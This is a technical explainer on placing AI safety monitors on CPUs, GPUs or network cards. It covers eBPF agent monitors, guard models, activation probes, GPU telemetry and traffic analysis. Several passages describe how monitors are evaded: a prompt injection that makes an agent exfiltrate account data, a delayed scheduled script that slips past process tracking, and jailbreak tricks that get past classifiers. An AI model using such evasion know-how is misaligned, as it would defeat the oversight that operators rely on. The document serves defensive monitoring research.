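# Running AI Safety Monitors on Network Hardware, CPUs or GPUs

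## Where can a monitor run, and why move it off the processor it watches?

A runtime monitor is software or hardware that observes a running AI workload, evaluates what it observes, and reports or intervenes. The workload may be a training run, a chatbot or an agent, which is a language model connected to a program that carries out the model's instructions on a computer. A monitor's placement is the chip it runs on, which can be the server's central processor (CPU), one of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the model's arithmetic, or a chip on the card that connects the server to the data centre's network.

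When the monitored model is an agent, where the monitor runs affects security. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined widely used coding agents in *Ring-0 by Default* and found that, by default, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent. If the monitor runs under the same user, the agent can access it.

### Inside one AI server

NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a typical large AI server. NVIDIA lists two Intel CPUs with 2 terabytes of memory between them, and eight GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each. The CPUs, their memory and their operating system make up the host. The GPUs hold the model and pass data to each other over NVLink, a direct connection that bypasses the CPUs and network cards. NVLink is also by far the fastest path in the machine. According to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, each GPU in the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, has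 1,800 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, while the network card beside it carries 100 gigabytes (800 gigabits) per second.

The server connects to two networks. The back-end (or east-west) network links GPUs in different servers or racks, and the front-end (or north-south) network links the server to users, storage and the internet. The two networks use different cards; in the DGX B300, eight ConnectX-8 cards connect the GPUs to the back-end network, and two BlueField-3 cards connect the server to the storage and management networks.

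"Network card" covers very different devices. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (Kfoury, Choueiri and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three generations. A traditional card only moves packets between the wire and the host. An offload card also does fixed tasks such as computing checksums. A SmartNIC is programmable, so its owner can decide what it does to the traffic. A data processing unit (DPU) is a SmartNIC with its own processor cores, memory and operating system, in effect a small second computer in the server. Vendors use the names loosely, and Intel sells comparable cards as infrastructure processing units. The BlueField-3 is a DPU that combines a ConnectX-7 network interface with 8 to 16 Arm cores and 32 gigabytes of memory (*Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs*, 2026).

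In this server, the only cards that can run an ordinary monitoring program are on the front-end network, because the eight fast back-end cards beside the GPUs are simpler. In newer machines, NVIDIA's BlueField Astra architecture also gives the DPU control over the back-end cards.

The motherboard also holds another computer, the baseboard management controller, which has its own network port and keeps running when too few power supplies work for the server to boot. According to Cisco's guide to one of its own AI servers, an administrator can use the controller to open a remote console, choose what the machine boots from, and upgrade firmware. The controller matters here mainly because anyone with its password can get around a monitor by restarting the server with different software.

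### One agent request

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why last night's software build failed and to post the cause on the team's web page. Suppose also that one server runs both the model and the agent's tools. (Many deployments split the two, with the agent program on a developer's laptop and the model in a data centre.)

1. The request arrives over the front-end network. The network card writes it into the host's memory by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes memory without the CPU copying the data.
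2. Software on the CPU decrypts the request, adds the agent's standing instructions, cuts the text into tokens (fragments of words) and passes them to the GPUs.
3. The GPUs compute the reply one token at a time. When a model is too large for one GPU, intermediate results cross NVLink, and when it spans several servers they cross the back-end network too.
4. The tokens return to the CPU. The agent program recognises a command among them, for example one that opens a log file, and runs it as an ordinary process on the host.
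5. The contents of the log go back to the GPUs as new input. The model's next command opens a connection to the team's web page, and data leaves the server through the network card.

The conversation exists as readable text on the host in steps 2 and 4, and a guard model (a second model that classifies the first one's inputs or outputs) would normally read it there. The model's internal numerical state exists on the GPUs in step 3, so an activation probe (a small classifier that reads this state) has to get its data there. The front-end card handles steps 1 and 5. If the log file is on a local disk, step 4 produces no network traffic, and neither would a command that deleted the file.

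### Observing, deciding and enforcing

A monitor observes, decides and enforces, and these three parts of its work can run on different chips. *Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) describes an early prototype for detecting rootkits, which are programs that alter an operating system to hide an intruder. The prototype ran on a single-board computer on an add-in card inside the server. Every 30 seconds the card read parts of the host's memory by DMA, computed a fingerprint of the operating system's core (the kernel), and compared it with a fingerprint from a time when the developers believed the system was clean. It sent any difference over its own cable to a laptop, where a person decided whether an administrator had loaded a driver or an attacker had broken in. Nothing enforced that decision automatically. In the developers' own tests, the card detected all twelve rootkits they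 tried within 30 seconds of installation and reduced the host's performance by less than 1%. DOCA Argus, NVIDIA's threat-detection software for BlueField cards, also inspects host memory from the card.

*SADRA* (Rasifard, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2026) puts all three parts in one circuit. Its programmable network cards check every request a program makes for memory in another machine, and immediately reject the request if the program lacks permission. The prototype carried 89.5 gigabits per second with the checks on, compared with 90 to 91 without them.

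A design can also combine different kinds of hardware. For example, a guard model on a GPU could flag a session as dangerous and send the network card a rule to drop that session's connections.

Copilot is an out-of-band monitor, which means it watches the workload without making it wait. SADRA is inline, so an action must pass the monitor before it proceeds. A BlueField card supports both arrangements. *SkimROOT* (2025), which used a BlueField-3 to filter physics data, describes one mode in which the card handles all traffic in and out of the host, and another in which it acts as a separate server and the host's traffic bypasses it.

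Even in the first mode, "inline" may not mean that a program on the card can examine every packet at length. *System Hardware & Components* describes all of the host's network communication as flowing through a virtual switch control plane on the card's Arm cores. *A Survey on Heterogeneous Computing Using SmartNICs and Emerging Data Processing Units* (2025) instead classes BlueField as "off-path", with cores outside the direct line of traffic and an internal switch that sends them only selected packets. The two accounts are compatible if software on the cores sets the rules (the control path) and switching hardware applies them to every packet (the data path).

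### Anderson's three requirements

The usual standard for an inline monitor comes from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the study explained why the commercial systems of the time could not safely allow it. Their operating systems had more than 100,000 instructions, and so much of that code had unrestricted access to memory that a hostile user had many places to look for a flaw. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a running program to reach data, devices or other programs against the user's permissions. The monitor must meet three requirements.

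- It must always be invoked. No access may go around it, and that includes accesses by the operating system itself.
- It must be tamper-proof. If anyone can alter it, through software or by hand, nobody can vouch for what it does.
- It must be small enough to verify, so that analysis and testing can show it to be complete and correct.

Li and colleagues point out that a rule in an agent's prompt ("never delete files") meets none of these requirements. Checks inside the agent's individual tools do somewhat better, but they fail the first requirement because, as the same researchers found, an action refused by one tool could still go through another. *Kairos* (2026) proposes an agent monitor at the host's input and output layer for a similar reason, since a monitor at the tool level receives only the actions that the agent declares. Monitoring at the lower layer meets the first requirement.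 The design assumes the other two, and tamper-proofness is a strong assumption on a machine where a capable agent is running.

Rasifard and colleagues claim two of the three properties for the network card. They say the check runs on every remote request and that software on the host cannot alter it. This does not cover every action, as the example of the local log file showed. A monitor on the network card is also not necessarily small enough to verify. SADRA's checks are fixed hardware logic, and its designers proved security properties for a formal model of them. But the BlueField-3 in *SkimROOT* ran Ubuntu Linux, a general-purpose operating system vastly larger than those Anderson considered too big to check. A monitor that depends on such a system avoids the host's bugs but is exposed to bugs in the card's own operating system.

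Two kinds of monitor fail part of the test wherever they run. An out-of-band monitor fails the first requirement because it only takes readings at intervals. Copilot, for example, misses any change that an intruder makes and undoes between two readings. A guard model fails the third because nobody can yet verify a large neural network in Anderson's sense. Designers can reduce this problem by letting the large model only recommend what to block and having a small, simple component enforce it. This makes the blocking reliable, but whether the right things get blocked still depends on the model.

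### The case for moving outward

Once an attacker controls a host's operating system, a monitor that depends on it is easy to blind and may even start to report false data, as Garfinkel and Rosenblum describe for conventional security software in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*. Moving the monitor into the kernel offers limited protection, since many operating systems let privileged programs modify the running kernel. If a monitor on the host crashes, the workload usually continues without it, which engineers call failing open. Copilot avoided depending on the host's operating system by reading memory and sending reports without using its kernel.

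Resources are the second consideration. Cloud companies began to develop advanced network cards after they found that about 30% of their processor cores were busy with networking, storage, security and other infrastructure work, according to the 2025 survey of DPUs. That figure doesn't measure the load from AI monitors, but a monitor on the host would compete for the same cores. On a DPU, the monitor has its own cores, so it can keep running even if a runaway workload takes all of the host's CPU time. The card does use extra electrical power, which one estimate in the same survey puts at 6 to 13% for a particular application.

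The third consideration is who controls the machine. Garfinkel and Rosenblum's solution was to run the monitor in a hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath the operating system that divides one computer into several virtual ones. From there, the monitor can inspect all of a virtual machine's memory and intercept its use of hardware, but software inside the virtual machine cannot tamper with the monitor. They cite hypervisors of about 30,000 lines of code, small enough to make meeting Anderson's third requirement conceivable. If every AI workload ran on a hypervisor controlled by the operator (the company that runs the server), there would be less reason to run monitors on network cards. But some tenants (customers who rent servers) take the whole physical machine, with no hypervisor beneath their software. Such a tenant can delete anything the operator installs on the host, but the operator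 can keep sole control of the network card. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls the card's position a natural security boundary and gives Amazon's Nitro system, which uses network cards to isolate customers' virtual machines, as the working example.

### What distance costs

Moving a monitor off the processor it watches makes it harder for the monitor to tell what the workload is doing. Garfinkel and Rosenblum distinguish two ways to defeat a monitor: attack, which disables it, and evasion, which disguises the activity so that the monitor fails to recognise it. Running the monitor farther from the workload protects it against attack but makes evasion easier. A monitor on the network has to infer events inside the host from traffic, which an attacker can shape to make that inference hard or impossible. Reading the host's memory from outside recovers part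 of the view, but the monitor receives raw bytes and needs an accurate model of the operating system's data structures to interpret them.

In the machines that Rasifard and colleagues study, a check at the far end of a connection also cannot identify the program that made a request, because its only information about the origin comes from a host that may be compromised. A check at the near end can tie the request to a program, but may rely on permissions that have since been withdrawn. The researchers conclude that neither position is sufficient alone and put a check at both ends.

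A third limit is computing power. The BlueField-3 has 32 gigabytes of memory for all its tasks, while a single B300 GPU has nine times as much. *A Chronological Analysis of the Evolution of SmartNICs* (2025), a literature review, found that security was the most common use of such cards, covered in 18% of the articles reviewed, while only 7.5% covered tasks specific to AI. It describes the cards as generally ill-suited to most of those tasks. A large guard model would therefore have to run somewhere else, even if the card could supply it with readable text.

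However, a monitor can be isolated from the system it watches without moving to a separate device. A hypervisor can provide this isolation, and so can a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the processor's own operating system cannot read or alter. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also points to the small management processors that many AI chips already contain. They have direct access to the chip's state, and being on the same silicon makes them harder to tamper with. So the reasons for moving a monitor off the host's CPU do not necessarily favor the network card.

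### Which adversary?

How much separation is worth depends on what the monitor has to withstand, and five cases recur.

The mildest case is a faulty workload, such as a training job with a memory leak or an agent that repeats a failing command thousands of times. It does not target the monitor, but it may still stop it by exhausting memory or crashing the machine they share. Separate resources therefore matter more here than resistance to tampering.

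An AI agent with high privileges is harder to classify. *ClawLess* (2026), a security model for agents, assumes that agents can mount sophisticated attacks against any security mechanism, and that something they read online will eventually lure them into malicious behaviour. These are design assumptions, not measurements, but they put the agent close to Anderson's "malicious user", who works from inside with legitimate access. Anderson chose that term partly to avoid fruitless arguments about motives, and saw no need to distinguish a foreign agent from a disgruntled individual. Motives can be set aside for AI agents too, because a monitor has to stop the same harmful command whether the model misunderstood its task, followed an instruction hidden on a web page, or pursued a goal of its own.

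An intruder must first gain access from outside, but may then control the whole operating system. Petroni and colleagues designed Copilot for a system that has already been compromised in this way.

A contract may give a tenant that much control from the first day. SADRA's threat model fits this case because in it the adversary controls all software on the host, including the hypervisor. Only the network cards and whatever can change their firmware or stored permissions are trusted.

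The last case is monitoring the operator, the company that owns the servers. A regulator, or another country under a treaty, may want assurance about what the operator's data centre is computing. The operator buys the network cards, installs their firmware and holds their passwords. That control makes the card a good place to monitor a tenant, but when the operator is the one being monitored, moving the monitor from the CPU to the card gains nothing unless somebody else can verify what the card is running.

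## What can a monitor on the CPU or the GPU see?

In the build-failure example, every file the agent opened and every program it started went through the host's operating system, so a monitor on the CPU has the most direct access to what the agent does. The GPUs computed the text that led to those actions, so a monitor there has the most direct access to what the text means.

### System calls and text on the host

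A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. The kernel keeps track of which process made the call and which process started that one. If the agent's tool call (a structured request to run a command or function) starts a script, the tool's log may record only the script's name, but the kernel handles every file the script opens.

The conversation is readable on the host even when the model runs in another data centre. In that case, the agent program encrypts its messages with TLS, the standard protocol for secure internet connections, using a software library inside its own process. The host's memory therefore holds the plain text of the prompt before it is encrypted and of the reply after it is decrypted.

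On Linux, a monitor can observe both the system calls and the text with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. Before the kernel accepts a program, a verifier checks that it will finish and that it uses only the memory it is allowed to. An administrator can attach the program to a point such as the system call that opens files or the encryption function in a TLS library, without changing the agent's code, and the kernel runs the program whenever execution reaches that point.

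Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built a monitor for AI agents this way. It works in four steps:

1. eBPF programs attached to the TLS library copy prompts before encryption and replies after decryption.
2. Others record program starts, file accesses and network connections, and discard events from any process that is not the agent or one of its descendants.
3. A program outside the kernel links actions to replies. It looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and for file names, addresses or commands that occur in both.
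4. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

In one test, the researchers asked an agent to build a piece of software whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server, disguised as a step in the build. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified a mismatch between the agent's actions and its stated goal. Monitoring slowed three programming tasks, each run three times, by 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%, an average of 2.9%. The second model works in the background, so these times do not reflect the resources needed to run it.

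AgentSight follows only the agent's own family of processes, so it is easy to evade. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a malicious script and schedule it to run an hour later. The system's scheduler started the script, so the process had no family link to the agent, and the delay was far longer than AgentSight's time window. AgentLoupe instead gives each prompt a label. It keeps the label in the kernel and passes it on to every process, file and network connection that the resulting actions touch. When the scheduler opened the script, the label carried over, and the monitor traced the outgoing connection back to the original prompt.

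The labels slowed the three tasks in that study by 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same machine. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or fail to spread when they should. Neither study reports a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so the evidence that these monitors catch misbehaving agents comes from a handful of staged incidents. There is better evidence that they slow tasks only slightly, since two teams measured AgentSight and got similar figures.

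### Why meaning is easiest to read on the GPU

A system call reveals little about its purpose. Deleting a folder may be routine tidying or sabotage, depending on what the user asked for. Judging which it is usually takes a second language model, called a guard model, which in practice needs a GPU. A guard model reads text. An activation probe instead reads the main model's internal activations, which are lists of thousands of numbers that each layer produces for every token to represent it in context.

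Suppose a user hides a question about a dangerous chemical inside a riddle. A filter that reads the riddle may find nothing wrong, but the main model has to work out the real question before it can answer, and a probe can read the model's activations from that point on. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that these internal states are harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output.

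*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a limit to this advantage. The model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain information about a future action that the complete text lacks. A monitor with all of the text and unlimited computing power would do at least as well as a probe. The probe needs less computation, however, because the main model has already interpreted the text.

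### From input to action

Guard models and probes follow the same sequence, and Anthropic's classifiers are a well-documented example of both.

1. The input to the guard model is the user's prompt and then the reply, in batches of tokens as the main model produces them. The input to the probe is the activations for each token.
2. The monitor computes a score. For a simple (linear) probe this is z = w·a + b, where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples and b is a constant. Averaging over neighbouring tokens keeps one odd word from triggering an alarm.
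3. The monitor compares the score with a threshold. The developers choose it in advance, for instance so that the monitor flags 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations.
4. Above the threshold, the system acts. It can stop the reply, pass the exchange to a more accurate monitor, or switch to a different model. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic often does the last of these, and a less capable model answers the request.

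Anthropic's first classifiers were guard models that checked prompts and replies separately. Anthropic reported that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes how attackers exploited the use of separate monitors for prompts and replies. Some scattered a forbidden question through a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. Others told the model to call chemicals "food flavorings" in its reply, which looks harmless to a monitor that has not read the prompt. The researchers therefore had one guard model read both sides of the conversation. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities,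 but it used 50% more computation than the previous system.

A cascade reduced the computation needed for monitoring. In the final version, a linear probe scores all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a guard model, and a weighted average of the two scores determines the outcome. The probe can run on every token because it takes little computation. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate guard model. In a month of tests on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so 0.05% is an upper limit on false refusals. Anthropic estimates the added computation at about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

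Testers then spent more than 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts trying to break the system. They found one serious vulnerability, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier cascade without the probe had let through five such attacks in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, one would expect fewer than two in 198,000, so the result shows that the new system, which needs much less compute, is about as hard to break, but not that the probe made it harder to break.

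That was in January 2026, and the testers worked by hand for a reward. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports a later test of Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that searches for prompts the classifier fails to flag. On 25 harmful biology prompts, the method had a 92% to 100% success rate in getting past Anthropic's deployed classifier, depending on which of three Claude models it protected, and the models lost less than 5% of their capability. Twenty-five prompts is a small set, but the result is bad enough that the January figures should not be taken as evidence of protection against a well-resourced attacker.

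### Probes at Google

Google DeepMind's probes have a harder task, because requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble requests for help with ordinary security work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares probes that monitor prompts given to Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same model used as a guard. The table gives the share of prompts each monitor got wrong.

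| Prompts | Selected probe | Simple averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts (false alarms) | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security (false alarms) | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests (missed) | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts (missed) | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Attacks built up over several messages (missed) | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
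| Attacks that another model rewrote as stories (missed) | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The 99.1% arises because one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens hardly changes the average. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so a short harmful passage still stands out.

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the guard model. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, using the probe for clear cases and the guard model for the uncertain 8%. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either monitor alone, though the error bars are wide. Their work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini, and OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. However, the last two rows of the table are a poor result for anything meant to stop a determined person.

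### Setting the threshold

Researchers often summarise a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A probe can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. Gao used probes to predict whether an agent would carry out a malicious instruction planted in tool output it had just read. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once in ten attempts. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases beforehand and treats the test as underpowered. In two other settings, monitors that combined activations with visible text caught 64% and 72% at the same nominal false-alarm rate.

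False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because a monitor may check an agent many times during one task. If each check has a false-alarm probability p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5% and ten checks, that is about 40%. A rate that seems tolerable for a chatbot could interrupt a large share of an agent's longer tasks.

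Thresholds can also go out of date when the underlying model is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with an updated version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while the AUROC hardly changed, so a developer who checked only the AUROC would have missed the problem. Rescoring a stored set of harmless prompts and resetting the threshold fixed it. But when well-chosen harmful prompts made up just 1% of that stored set, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

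Choosing the threshold is partly a choice about who bears the errors. For Fable 5, Anthropic set its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were probably harmless, with a larger margin than for any earlier model, and accepted that this would frustrate users.

### Power, utilisation and memory traffic

A GPU also has counters for its physical activity, including power draw, temperature, clock speeds, the share of time its processors are busy, and traffic to and from the host. Programs usually read them through NVML, NVIDIA's management library. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), reading nine of these counters once a second does not measurably slow the workload, whereas continuous detailed profiling with one of NVIDIA's debugging tools adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. The counters can help tell one kind of computation from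 another, but they contain none of the model's text, so a model writing a poem and one writing malware may well produce similar readings.

Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, looked for signs of misuse in such readings. They recorded 20 measurements ten times a second on an NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre GPU, under six conditions. Three were normal: an idle GPU, a stand-in for training and a stand-in for running a small model. The other three imitated cryptocurrency mining, theft of a model's weights by copying GPU memory to the host, and Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows.

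The six conditions fall in different places on plots of their averages. Training drew 349 watts with the processors almost fully busy, and Rowhammer drew 237 watts at the same utilisation. The imitation miner drew 87 watts at a reported utilisation of zero and a fast clock. The stand-in for running a model also showed zero utilisation, with an even faster clock, although Benda and colleagues call that combination uncharacteristic of any legitimate workload. Traffic to the host separated the two, at 41 kilobytes per second for the miner and 627 for the model.

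The imitation theft is the most interesting case for AI safety, and the counters measured it poorly. The program repeatedly copied one gigabyte to the host, but the traffic counter averaged 603 kilobytes per second, slightly less than for the ordinary model. At that speed a single copy would take almost half an hour, and the recordings lasted five minutes, so the counter probably missed most of the transfer. The copying stood out mainly because the GPU drew less power than when idle. A thief who copied the weights while the GPU was busy with normal work would not leave that sign, and Benda and colleagues acknowledge that quiet theft might go undetected.

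The study gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and one GPU model and five synthetic programs would hardly be enough to estimate either usefully. It proposes a separate security chip, stacked on the processor, that would keep working if the operating system were compromised. The experiment did not test that chip; an ordinary user's program on the host took every reading through NVML.

### What these placements miss

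The CPU and the GPU together handle everything the agent reads, writes and does on the server. Monitors there therefore have access to the most information, although any one monitor receives much less than all of it.

A guard model scores only the text that the serving software sends it. If someone starts a second copy of the model without the guard, or an agent's script calls a different model on the same server, the guard gets no input. Probes have the same weakness because the serving software has to supply the activations. The monitors also cover only the subjects their developers trained them on. Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers screen for weapons information, and the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested check prompts, but not replies, for cyberattacks, so neither would flag an agent that deletes the wrong folder.

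The GPU also has no direct record of what a command did. If the agent replies with an instruction to build a program, a monitor on the GPU has only the text of that instruction and whatever output comes back, even if the build script also sent passwords to a stranger. An eBPF monitor would record that connection, but it captures text only if someone has attached it to the right function in the right encryption library. AgentLoupe recognises conversations with a model by keywords from OpenAI's and Anthropic's message formats, so it could miss conversations in another format.

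All of these monitors depend to some degree on the host's kernel, so an intruder who controls it can give them false readings. eBPF programs run inside the kernel, and NVML reads the GPU's counters through a driver that also runs in the kernel. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) says that, apart from the detection rate, the counters' main vulnerability is that they depend on software the operator controls. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes putting the counters and the checking circuit on the GPU itself, so that the measurement would not depend on the host's software.

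An intruder on the host could also get around a guard model on a separate, uncompromised GPU, unless something such as a trusted execution environment protects the path to it. The host normally passes the text to the guard model and receives its verdict, so the intruder could send a harmless conversation in place of the real one.

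## What can a network card learn from the traffic?

A monitor on the network card can work from network traffic instead of relying on the host's kernel. But it then has access only to data that enters or leaves the server, and encryption hides the content of much of that data.

### What each packet carries

Traffic reaches the card in packets, each with headers, which hold the addresses and other delivery information, and a payload, which holds a piece of the data. NVIDIA's *DOCA Flow* documents the library for sorting packets in a BlueField card's hardware. The hardware can match packets by the sender's and receiver's addresses, the protocol, and the port number, which usually indicates the kind of service. It can also match both sets of headers when one packet is wrapped inside another, and count the packets that match a rule. Together with packet lengths and arrival times, this information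 gives a record of which machines exchanged data, when and how much.

The fields on NVIDIA's list are in the headers, so reading a payload requires a program on the card's Arm cores. In a common arrangement, the first packet of a new connection matches no rule, so the hardware sends it to the cores. The program examines the packet and installs a rule, and the hardware handles the rest of the connection. The program therefore reads only the first packet and gets only counts for the others. It can have the hardware send it every packet, but then the cores have to process packets as fast as the link delivers them.

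### Where the encryption ends

Even a program that receives every packet can read the payloads only if the encryption ends in the right place.

Many data centres have a gateway that accepts users' TLS connections, decrypts the requests and forwards them to the servers. If the gateway forwards them unencrypted, the server's card receives the prompt and the reply as readable text. But when an agent opens its own TLS connection to a website, the host encrypts the data before it reaches the card. The operator could force outgoing connections through a proxy that decrypts them, but then the monitor might as well run on the proxy.

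If the host encrypts and decrypts the traffic, the card can't read the payloads. It can still read the packet headers and measure packet sizes and timing. Most TLS connections also reveal the website's name when they open.

The card can also do the encryption itself, for example with IPsec, which encrypts whole packets between two machines or sites. NVIDIA offers IPsec on both the BlueField-2 and the BlueField-3, and says that on the BlueField-2 the host need not know that the card encrypts its traffic. A program on the card can read these packets without their IPsec layer. If a program on the host has already applied TLS, however, the data inside the packets is still encrypted.

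Some cards can also take over part of TLS. Kfoury and colleagues describe a version where software on the host negotiates the keys and the card's hardware encrypts and decrypts the packets. In a prototype on a BlueField card, the card also handled the negotiation, with 5.9 times the throughput of a single CPU core. The text is then unencrypted at some point on the card, but a monitoring program would need access to that part of the hardware to read it.

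What the card can read also depends on how the workload encrypts its data. If an agent program encrypts traffic inside its own process, the card never gets the keys. Anyone who wants to hide data can also encrypt it before sending it, so that even a card behind a decrypting gateway can't read it.

### What sizes and timing reveal

Encryption hides the text of a message but not its length. With the ciphers that TLS normally uses, the encrypted version is as long as the original plus a small constant. Chatbot traffic reveals more because chatbots usually stream a reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. An observer can therefore see the size of each message and the time between messages. One attack worked out token lengths from the sizes and used a language model to guess the text. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), the attack reconstructed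 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether the sizes and gaps also reveal what a user asked about. The Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted replies. Then they trained classifiers on the recordings and tested them on 20 versions kept out of the training data.

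Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of target conversations that the classifier catches, and a perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text gives this score as above 98%, but its results list only 13 models at 98% or more.) For most models, sizes alone were enough. The attack did worst against Google's Gemini, Amazon's Nova and a small Microsoft model, with scores of 71% to 84%.

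A safety monitor would be looking for something rare, so false alarms matter more than these scores suggest. McDonald and Bar Or project that with one target conversation for every 10,000 others, the classifiers for 17 models could catch 20% of the targets with no false alarms. But their figures imply that each test contained only about 2,300 unrelated questions, and one false alarm among those would have cut the projected precision at 20% recall from 100% to less than 5%. Microsoft's blog post about the work, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also cautions that the precision figures are projections from limited data.

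The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025, before publishing. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or did not respond. OpenAI and Microsoft now add a field of random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed reply, and Mistral does something similar. In a test on GPT-4o-mini hosted by Microsoft, this padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk to its own service no longer practical, but 92.9% is still slightly higher than the attack's score against Claude 3 Haiku without padding. Every such fix also removes information that a safety monitor on the network card could use.

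Agents produce more varied traffic than chatbots because they stop to use tools. Zhang, Deng and colleagues recorded encrypted traffic between users and agent services (*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, 2025). Image generation, for instance, produced some text, then a wait, then a large burst of data. Their classifier distinguished five kinds of agent behaviour with 94.1% accuracy and could usually identify which of 50 agents a user was talking to.

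It is much harder to tell from traffic whether an activity is harmful than to tell what kind of activity it is. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran ten small open models on their own server. From traffic alone, they identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. Using only the traffic from the replies, a classifier sorted prompts into six categories with 67% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. It caught 71% of the prompts in one of those categories, adversarial requests. About two thirds of the prompts it flagged as adversarial were adversarial, but such requests made up a sixth of the test. If they made up one in a thousand, the same error rates would mean that only about one alarm in a hundred was correct.

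These classifiers also lose accuracy when conditions change. Pouryousef and colleagues trained one to identify which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was working on, and it was right 83% of the time. When they tested it on teams that coordinated differently, accuracy fell to 52%. Every test case also belonged to one of the ten kinds, but a real monitor would encounter tasks that fit none of them.

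### Bytes without a layout

On the back-end network, GPUs in different servers exchange data by remote direct memory access (RDMA). A network card in one server reads the data from memory and sends it to a card in the other, which writes it into memory there. *RDMACell* (2026) describes these transfers as bypassing the operating system, so a host monitor that records system calls would miss them. The transfers all pass through a network card, though, usually with ordinary network headers.

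The payloads are mostly long runs of numbers. In training, they include gradients, which determine how the software will adjust the model's weights. When a model is split across several servers, they include activations. They can also include the KV cache, which holds intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every token. NVIDIA expects agents to make this cache large enough that it will increasingly move between GPU servers and storage.

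Even without encryption, the card receives these numbers as bytes, with nothing to indicate which layer they came from, which number format they use or how the software divided them among the GPUs. An activation probe needs the activations of a particular layer for a particular token, so it could not run on this traffic without these details. The host's software could supply them, but then the monitor would depend on the host again.

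### Patterns of training and inference

The pattern of transfers is easier to use than their content. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed training runs on a commercial platform from records of which GPUs exchanged data, when and how much. GPUs in a training job exchange data only with others in the same job, so one minute of records was enough to sort 2,880 GPUs into 19 jobs. The researchers confirmed this grouping with the teams that ran the jobs.

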